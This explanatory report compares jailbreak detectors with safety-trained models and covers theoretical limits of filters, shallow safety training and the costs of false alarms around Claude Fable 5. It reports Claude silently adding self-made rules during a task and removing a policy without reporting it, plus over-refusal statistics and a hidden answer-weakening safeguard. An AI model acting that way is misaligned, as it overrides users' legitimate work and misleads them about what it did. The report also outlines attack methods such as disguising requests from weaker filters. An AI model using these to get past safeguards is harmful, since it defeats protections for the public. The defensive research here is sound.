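The team tested this on Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It reduced the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack in the test, from 75% to 26% on Vicuna, from 31% to 10% on Llama 2 and from 60% to 29% on Qwen2.5. It reduced the success rates of the other four attacks to 11% or less. The team also compared it with two separate classifiers on jailbreaks that had already worked.

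| Detector | AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks caught (Vicuna / Llama 2 / Qwen2.5) | False alarms on AlpacaEval | False alarms on IFEval, another set of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 49% / 32% / 18% | 0% | 4% |
| GuardReasoner | 76% / 68% / 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Noise method | 65% / 68% / 52% | 0–1% | 0–2% |

GuardReasoner caught at least as many of these attacks on every model, but at a false positive rate that few operators would accept. That rate is puzzling because Wang and colleagues also tested GuardReasoner on AlpacaEval, and no guardrail in their study had a false positive rate above 8.3% there. A detector's results can evidently depend a great deal on how researchers set it up.

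The paper measures speed in attempts rather than seconds. The noise method needed an average of about 3 attempts per prompt on Llama 2 and 18 on Qwen2.5 to reach its full detection rate. Harmless messages should take the most attempts, because the system clears a message only after using up all its attempts. In tests, a limit of 50 attempts was enough for a detection rate of about 90%.

To deal with new attacks, the detector in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) collects known jailbreaks, research papers about attack methods and examples of harmful replies, and compares each conversation with them. When it misses a malicious message but catches the reply, it stores the message for later comparisons.

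On ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. Results on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar. The paper's combined accuracy scores imply false positive rates of roughly 2% for GuardrailAgent and under 1% for Llama Guard 4. GuardrailAgent caught every example of two well-known role-play templates, which its collection probably already contained. It caught only 70.0% to 76.9% of attacks from PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an attack on another.

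These detection rates don't show how many of the attacks would have failed anyway. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured attack success directly. Fluent attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a defence and 3% of the time with a guard model, a language model used as a safety classifier. Five of the six other safeguards, including a prompt that primed the model to refuse, made no clear difference.

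That study also found that the automated judge sometimes refused to grade answers, although all of these answers were substantial replies, not refusals. Counting these cases as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

Detectors also vary too much to treat them as a single method. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models and found that the best one depended on the measure. Some smaller models beat larger ones from the same family. Some attacks made two of the guard models write harmful content, including disinformation articles, instead of classifying it.

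### The comparison still missing

Most of these detector studies used small or old models, some deliberately. Chang and colleagues chose targets with weak safety training to make the detector's contribution easier to see. That makes sense for testing a detector, but it removes the competing defence from the experiment. Lin and colleagues tested their method on two larger company-hosted models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, where it caught between 56% and 83% of jailbreaks, but they did not compare it with retraining either model. The tests of TERM, which adjusts the model's computation as it writes, also used small models.

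None of these studies compares a detector with a retrained generator on the same frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and public studies that do may not exist. A fair test would expose a retrained copy of the model and a copy behind a detector to the same new attacks, with both refusing the same share of harmless requests.

Developers have published only partial evidence on this comparison. When Anthropic replayed human attacks to test its Constitutional Classifiers, the classifiers stopped far more of them than the model's ordinary safety training did, but that training was not designed for those attacks. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show that targeted training can achieve much more, but OpenAI compared it with earlier models, not with the same model behind a detector.

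The 2020 ranking of the two defences may not apply to current models, because baked-in safety taught a small chatbot to imitate one kind of evasion, whereas developers now train models to reason about a request and reward them for safe, useful answers. There is much stronger evidence for adding a good detector to a model with some safety training than for replacing that training with a detector.

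## Which holds up when the attacker adapts

Most of the tests compared so far used attacks that researchers had collected in advance. A real attacker can watch how a defence responds and try something else.

A defence's score on a fixed set of attacks is an average, but an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a defence stops 99% of the attacks in a test. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Learning from the failures should improve those odds.

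The problem affects both detectors and generators. A developer can train either one on known attacks, and it will probably do well on similar ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that more than 50 published defences from earlier machine-learning research failed once other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. It predicts that fewer failures will be exposed in language-model defences, because fewer researchers can afford the more expensive tests. A weak defence may keep its good reputation for longer as a result. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, adds that a general-purpose model has no single, well-defined task to secure, so researchers find it harder to agree on what counts as a successful defence.

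### Why detection is not an easy way round

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, examined the intuition that noticing an attack is easier than answering it correctly. The paper studies programs that label images, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the program mislabels it. An ordinary classifier has to label the altered picture correctly, while a detector may either label it correctly or reject it. This resembles the difference between a generator that answers a hostile message safely and a filter that discards it.

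Tramèr calls a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. The theorem says that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier works in two steps:

1. It runs the detector on the altered picture, $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
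2. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for a picture, $x'$, that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

The search always finds something, because the original picture, $x$, is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds must also be close to the original:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

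The detector is robust up to distance $\epsilon$, so any picture it accepts there has the right label.

The search would take an impractical amount of computing, but it needs no extra training data. That matters because a lack of data seems to limit the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, though Tramèr acknowledges that this is not certain. If it is true, a very robust detector should be about as surprising as a very robust classifier.

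Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy, while the best known classifier managed 30% against alterations of the same size. The main reason for the gap was that most of the developers had tried only fixed attacks. Where researchers had mathematical guarantees instead of test scores, the best detector and the best classifier were close, at 37% and 39%.

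The theorem does not carry over directly to dialogue. It applies when there is a measure of distance between inputs and the attack is a small change to an input with a known right answer. Two requests with the same purpose may share no words, while adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A jailbreak may also have no harmless original to recover, in which case the right answer is to refuse. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that filtering a chat is as hard as training a safe generator, but it does give good reason to distrust high detection scores measured only on fixed attacks.

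### What a filter cannot tell from text

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make two arguments about filters that judge what a text means. One concerns computer code, which many dialogue models can write. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it has a given kind of behaviour, so no filter can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

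The other argument applies to any reply of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its reply by any reversible rule the user gives it, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden after rewriting if the user can turn it back. For any reply, some reversible rule would turn a forbidden text into exactly that reply. A filter that checks only the reply has no information about which rules the user knows, so it can't rule this out. A filter that follows the definition strictly must therefore allow everything or block everything.

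This standard is very demanding. A one-word greeting could stand for a page of instructions only if the user's rule already contained them, and then the model would have revealed nothing new. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually lack such knowledge and that models make mistakes when they follow complicated rules. They also say the strict result does not cover filters that read the prompt and the reply together, and they did not study filters that use the model's internal activations.

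Glukhov and colleagues also point out that an attacker could assemble something harmful from harmless parts, requesting each in a separate conversation. A trained generator that considers one conversation at a time is no more likely than a filter to recognise the whole. They cite a theoretical limit on training as well: if a model has any chance of producing a forbidden kind of output, some prompt exists that makes it likely.

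### When the filter is weaker than the model

Operators usually want a filter that needs far less computing than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a harmful request could be disguised so that such a filter misses it but the model still understands it.

Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that take little work to create but a long computation to open, which extra computers cannot speed up. A design from 1996 relies on repeated squaring:

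$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers, $r$ is a random number, $t$ is the number of squarings, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. If $n$ is 77, $r$ is 2 and $t$ is 10, for example, the exponent is 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a standard shortcut to reduce the exponent to 4, and gets $2^4 = 16$. Anyone else has to square ten times in a row to reach the same answer. A real puzzle uses primes too large for anyone to work out from $n$, and $t$ is chosen so that the model has time to finish the squarings but the filter does not.

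In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. Here the locked request supplies those numbers, so the message reads like any innocent one. The model in the proof works backwards from the words to the digits, opens the puzzle and obeys the request. The filter doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it can't tell the message from a harmless one and must either let both through or block both.

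The theorem shows that a model of this kind can exist, not that any real chatbot behaves this way. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses. They extend the result to much more powerful filters when the model cooperates with the attacker, and to some filters that reword prompts instead of blocking them.

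Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can pick out the harmful replies, even if it also reads the prompt and has more computing power than the model. But in this proof the harm is hidden inside a puzzle, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Their result is more relevant to a business plan with subtly harmful consequences than to readable instructions for a weapon.

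They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. Their proof doesn't show that training can guarantee it, because it gives no way to train the hidden behaviour out of the model. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that common training methods make harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. In their experiments, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful output, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence of a real limit, because their filters and measure of harm relied heavily on keywords.

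### What a filter can still achieve

A filter that misses some attacks can still be useful if it makes them take enough effort. In Anthropic's tests, four attacks on the older pair of classifiers got reasonably detailed answers to all the forbidden questions, and took their inventors an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. Only one attack achieved this against the single classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, and it took 100 hours. One attack is too few to establish a typical time, but the attackers could adapt to the defence as they worked, so the results are more relevant here than a score on a fixed test set.

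Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test while applying two attack methods that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. An attacker who wants correct instructions may therefore get past the filter and still receive wrong ones. However, the size of the drop depended on the method, and a better one might reduce accuracy much less.

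A filter that reads the prompt along with the reply avoids Glukhov and colleagues' strict result, because the prompt may contain the rule for rewriting the reply. Ball and colleagues' main theorem relies on the filter having less compute than the model, and probes address this imbalance by reusing the model's computation. If the model has to understand a disguised request before it can answer, a probe may be able to detect that understanding in the model's activations.

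*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this idea. It found that a model's activations can still indicate harm far into a reply, and that the signal becomes clearer as the harmful text gets longer. The signal was much stronger at special marker tokens inserted into the reply than at the model's own words. A probe may therefore miss information in the activations if it reads them at the wrong tokens. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that access to the activations comes with no guarantee.

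### Safety that stops after the first few words

Generators have a weakness that ordinary tests can miss. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared small open models with and without safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

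Those opening words prevented most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. That model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but starting its replies with a refusal lowered the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. A text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of a reply.

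The probability of a complete harmful reply, $h$, to a request, $x$, shows why this can go unnoticed:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the chance that the reply starts with the harmful reply's first token, $h_1$. The second is the chance that the rest follows. If training reduces the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even when the second factor is 1. An ordinary test measures only the product, so the model looks safe. But if an attacker gets the model past the first token, the chance of the harmful reply is just the second factor, which training may hardly have changed.

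Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples and rewards. People who write example answers do not start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training assigns a high probability to the rest of it, so training has little to correct in the later words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to how language models learn from sequences, whichever safety-training method the developer uses.

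Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training Llama 2 on 256 recovery examples, in which a refusal could interrupt a harmful answer. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its original answers.

When the first 40 tokens of a reply were harmful, the original model continued with a harmful answer 57.0% of the time and the retrained model did so 4.5% of the time. Two other kinds of attack succeeded 36.5% to 84.3% of the time before retraining and 1.0% to 19.0% of the time after it, depending on the attack and the test set. The model's score on a test of general usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the tests covered only known kinds of attack on one small model, and anyone able to train the model further on harmful examples could still weaken its safety.

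Later methods extend the protection further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Lyu and colleagues propose training the model to recover from harmful text at any point, including after it has begun to refuse.

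*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it decides whether to answer or refuse. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. But changing the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so the protection largely depends on the model deciding correctly.

Reasoning before answering may help in general. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models, and the three safest could all reason before answering. Those three differ from the others in many ways, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The study also found that safety still depended heavily on how a reply began. *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026) still described deep safety training as unsolved.

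### When a second layer helps

Using a trained generator with a detector can cover some of the weaknesses of each, but only if they fail on different attacks. If the two layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and only 1% of attacks get through. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, $\rho$ is 1 and 10% still get through, so the second layer has added nothing.

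This helps to explain why Cunningham and colleagues gained so much from combining a probe with a classifier. Combining two language-model classifiers improved protection only modestly, and the two ranked the jailbreak attempts more similarly than a probe and a classifier did. The probe and both classifiers were trained on similar data, so the advantage of adding a probe probably came from its use of the model's activations. A probe could also complement a generator whose training mainly protects the opening of a reply, because activations can reveal harm much later in the reply.

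Two layers that fail independently on a fixed set of attacks may not do so against an attacker who adapts, because that attacker will look for the cases where both fail, even if those cases are rare in the test. Developers can make such cases harder to find by giving the layers different training data or different information, as OpenAI tries to do by training its classifiers separately from its models' refusals. But multiplying the layers' failure rates still doesn't reliably predict the strength of the complete system, which has to be tested by attackers who can work against all the layers at once.

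## What false alarms cost people who are not attacking

Each layer of defence can also stop harmless messages. Attacks make up a tiny share of what people write to a chatbot, so even an accurate detector may flag far more harmless messages than attacks.

### Why most flagged messages are innocent

Suppose a dialogue model receives a million messages, 100 of them are attacks, and the detector catches 95. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 500 harmless messages, so about 84% of the flagged messages are harmless. With a rate of 0.38%, it flags about 3,800 harmless messages, or about 98% of the total flagged. The number of attacks is invented, but the false positive rates are similar to refusal figures Anthropic has reported for its Constitutional Classifiers.

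The general formula is

$$\text{innocent share of flags} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + d\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of messages that are attacks, $d$ is the share of attacks the detector catches, and $f$ is the false positive rate. When attacks are this rare, catching more of them barely changes the result. A detector that caught all 100 would still have an innocent share of 83% at the lower false positive rate. For half the flags to be real attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one harmless message in 10,500.

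False alarms make up a much smaller share of flags where attacks are common. If 10,000 of the million messages were attacks, the same detector would catch 9,500 and raise about 495 false alarms, so only 5% of its flags would be mistakes. On a general-purpose chatbot, where attacks are rarer, an operator that suspended every flagged user would mostly suspend innocent people.

Small false-alarm rates also add up over a conversation. Xu and colleagues' topic filter fired on 8% of harmless turns. At that rate, a filter would interrupt about 44% of conversations with seven replies, because $1 - 0.92^7 \approx 0.44$. At a rate of 0.3%, it would interrupt about 2% of them.

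These figures assume that flags are independent, which is unlikely. Someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. When flags cluster this way, they interrupt fewer conversations but affect the same people repeatedly.

### Why Fable 5 launched with broad classifiers

Anthropic accepted a high number of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

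At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified flags, and a session can contain many messages, so it is not a false positive rate. If every session had seven messages and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.7% of messages.

False-alarm rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the subject. Anthropic later said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that one of the newsletter's writers triggered a switch to Opus by asking "What is protein?" The same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

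Anthropic used a broad classifier mainly because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad classifier let people in other fields use the model straight away.

Harmless and harmful biology can also look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A person planning a weapon could describe their work in similar terms. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help, so the company considered a missed attack much worse than a false alarm.

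A simple calculation shows where this reasoning leads. Let $p$ be the chance that a message is an attack, $H$ the harm that blocking an attack would prevent, and $F$ the cost of blocking a harmless message. Blocking is worthwhile on average when

$$pH > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If $H$ is 100,000 times $F$, the operator should block any message with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attack. In the earlier example, the average message had a 1 in 10,000 chance, so this rule could justify blocking nearly every message.

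The argument for broad blocking depends on a realistic value for $H$, the harm a block prevents. $H$ is much smaller than the harm of a successful weapon, because most attackers would fail anyway and some could get the same help elsewhere. $F$, the harm of blocking a legitimate request, is also hard to estimate, since blocking a medical researcher could delay a treatment. Sending the request to another model instead of refusing it lowers $F$, which makes broader blocking easier to justify.

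### What the safety margin gains

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so a message has to look clearly safe to get through. This safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets slightly past the classifier may only unlock something harmless. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier Claude model's.

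Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives some evidence of the benefit. In one test, an automated attacker tried to get several Claude models to complete short hacking tasks, and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

The test does not separate the effect of the wider margin from other changes to the classifiers. Even with the wider margin, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to carry out a long one.

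### Two revisions in opposite directions

In July 2026, a revision of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards increased false alarms. Amazon researchers had earlier found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

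The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its own tests had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by its account the technique had given attackers no unique abilities.

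In August, Anthropic revised the biology classifier to make it less strict. It rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

For every 1,000 biology requests the old classifier would have sent to Opus, the new one would send about 150. Readers cannot tell from this figure how many of those 150 are mistakes. Anthropic expected the greatest improvement for everyday questions about health and education, such as how to interpret a lab result, and for clinical work by healthcare professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback to Opus, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet suitable for professional biology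 research or drug development.

Anthropic now uses similar safeguards on some of its Opus models, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The table shows where each model sends flagged requests.

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building leading language models | Extracting hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
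| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

### Who gets interrupted

How much a user loses from a fallback depends on how much better the first model's answer would have been. Opus can explain what protein is, so the person who asked that question lost very little. A molecular biologist may lose much more. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

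Programmers can also trigger cybersecurity classifiers without working on security. it-daily's *False Positives* cites developers who said Fable 5 would not scan source code for unused lines without switching to Opus. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project reportedly caused blocks or fallbacks. "Unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust, so a Rust programmer may be unable to avoid it.

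Similar complaints predate Fable 5. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed more than 30 reports of policy blocks on apparently harmless content, many more than in previous months. The figure comes from SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register. The classifier released with Opus 4.7 had reportedly flagged ordinary software development, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. One user said it rejected prompts in Russian. Others had approval for security work, but the system did not recognise their exemption when they connected through the API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software.

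The thirty complaints show that people can trigger false alarms because of their profession or language, and that an exemption programme helps only if the classifier applies it everywhere. They cannot establish a false positive rate, because most people who get a false alarm never report it and some reports may be wrong.

Anthropic has since expanded its exemptions. Its *Cyber Verification Program* offers qualifying security professionals three levels of access with less blocking, and a similar programme covers life sciences organisations. These programmes can reduce false alarms for the people most likely to trigger them, but applicants must first prove that they are legitimate.

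### What happens after a flag

In Anthropic's apps, a switch to Opus lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Changing back may trigger another switch, because the classifiers read the whole conversation, including the flagged message. Anthropic suggests editing that message before trying again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next.

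The cost depends on when the block happens and on the subject of the request. If a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it when the subject is biology, the development of leading language models, or distillation (extracting the model's abilities to train another model), but not when it is cybersecurity. Anthropic says that charging helps disrupt coordinated attacks, and that it charges only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. This implies that its cybersecurity classifiers have a higher false positive rate.

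If the block comes partway through a reply, Anthropic charges for the user's input and the text already written, whatever the category. Suppose a developer sends Fable 5.2 a 20,000-token document and the classifier stops the reply after 500 tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the interrupted attempt costs 18 cents. If Opus then answers, its reply costs extra, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of reprocessing the conversation. Software that sends thousands of similar documents could run up a significant bill for unfinished answers.

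On the API, automatic switching is off by default. A flagged request returns a reason for the block instead of an answer, so an application may stop working if its developer has not planned for this.

People can miss a switch to another model even when it is announced. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found that Claude Code recorded switches from Fable 5 to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Researchers measuring Fable 5's abilities had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus had completed.

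### When the generator refuses too much

Anthropic tests its models for over-refusal with prompts on sensitive but acceptable subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It runs the test with and without Claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the conversation. It measures safety with a separate set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, with system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, with system prompt |
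|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% | 97.71% | 98.29% |

All three models were safer with the system prompt but refused more harmless requests. Fable 5 gave about half as many unsafe replies, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. The extra refusals were easier to justify in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On these topics, Fable 5 went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 0.45%, but the share of longer test conversations it handled appropriately rose from 58% to 96%.

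The very low refusal rates are consistent with Fable 5's heavy blocking of biology at launch. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active, and counted only prompts that the model declined to engage with. A flagged question that Opus answered would therefore not count as a refusal. The prompts also covered a wide range of subjects, and may have included few questions about advanced biology.

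Models can refuse harmless requests much more often when those requests are close to a forbidden subject. GPT-6 Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, and undefended Gemma 2 refused 13.7% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. These figures come from different tests and cannot be used to rank the models, but they show that training does not eliminate false alarms.

A trained refusal can also be harder to diagnose than a classifier's block. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes how Claude increasingly treated ordinary questions as though they had a sinister purpose. Grush could not tell why. When a classifier sends a message to Opus, the user at least sees a notice that a safeguard caused the change.

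Mistakes learned in training usually take longer to correct, too. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch without changing the model. An operator can edit a system prompt quickly, but this may not fully correct a trained habit. Before launch, Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's system prompt to stop the model endorsing self-harm as a way of coping, but the new wording had less effect on this habit than on others. Anthropic said it would consider addressing this habit when training future models.

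### Answers weakened without notice

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that users could not see. When Anthropic's system detected a request for help with building leading language models, such as designing the systems that train them, Fable 5 still answered, but less effectively.

Anthropic has replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback, according to the current system card. The original wording still appears in several places, including Pearl's *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026), and lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. All three are generation-based defences, but a detector triggered them. A false alarm would therefore have given an innocent user a worse answer with no sign that the safeguard had been triggered.

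In a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 messages in a million, mostly in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened roughly 30% or more of their answers. The share would be lower if they were heavier users than average, as they probably were, but the overall rate is still a poor guide to the effect on a laboratory in the targeted field.

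Anthropic hid the safeguard partly to avoid false alarms. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, and Anthropic expected it to make very few mistakes. An attacker who gets a slightly worse answer instead of a visible block may not realise that the defence has acted, and so may not try something else.

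The same secrecy makes each mistake more harmful to an innocent user. Someone who sees a block can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it or spend days looking for an error in their own work. The operator also hears about fewer mistakes, because people cannot report false alarms they don't know about. Outsiders would have found it very hard to check Anthropic's expectation of few mistakes.

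The day after launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The critics included AI safety experts who usually agreed with the company. Some people still objected to withholding the help at all. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

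The episode made later mistakes look suspicious. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) explains that Anthropic had openly limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, to about the level of Opus 5.5. But a spokesperson said that Anthropic does not weaken answers about AI research while the model is in use. Anthropic announced the training limit, but individual answers carry no notice of it, so users can't easily distinguish its effects from ordinary mistakes.

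The spokesperson attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task. In one disputed case, the founder of a dating company said that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone. The founder said Claude appeared to agree to a policy on race, then removed it without reporting the change. Many people would want a model to object to such a feature, but an open refusal would have made the same objection and let the company decide what to do next. The unreported change left the company with software that did not work as it believed.

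Asking the model may not reveal whether an error was accidental or a deliberate restriction. One of the users who complained said that Claude would admit to a mistake but not explain it. Breunig argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, and a model could well give the same apology in either case. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review and remove the rules it has made for itself, which helps only those who already suspect that such rules exist.

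## How users take refusals, topic changes and partial answers

How badly a flag affects the user depends largely on the reply that follows. A novelist whose question about poisons is wrongly flagged might get a flat refusal, a new topic, or an answer without the dangerous details, and may react very differently to each.

### Five replies to the same question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such replies in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant tried four chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions and rated every reply immediately, giving 3,840 rated replies.

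The team gave participants a motive for asking questions that sounded harmless. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes that had stood the test of time might be told to act as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone looking for jokes that could offend a particular group. Each participant had one benign motive and one malicious motive with each chatbot. GPT-4o had written the chatbots' replies in advance, in five styles.

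| Reply | What the user gets | How participants took it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | A short statement that the chatbot can't answer | Worst |
| Refusal with explanation | A refusal and the reason for it | In between, and slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | A refusal and an offer of related, safer information | In between |
| Partial compliance | Vague, general information, with no sign that the chatbot is refusing | Best of the four refusals |
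| Full compliance | A complete, specific answer | Best overall |

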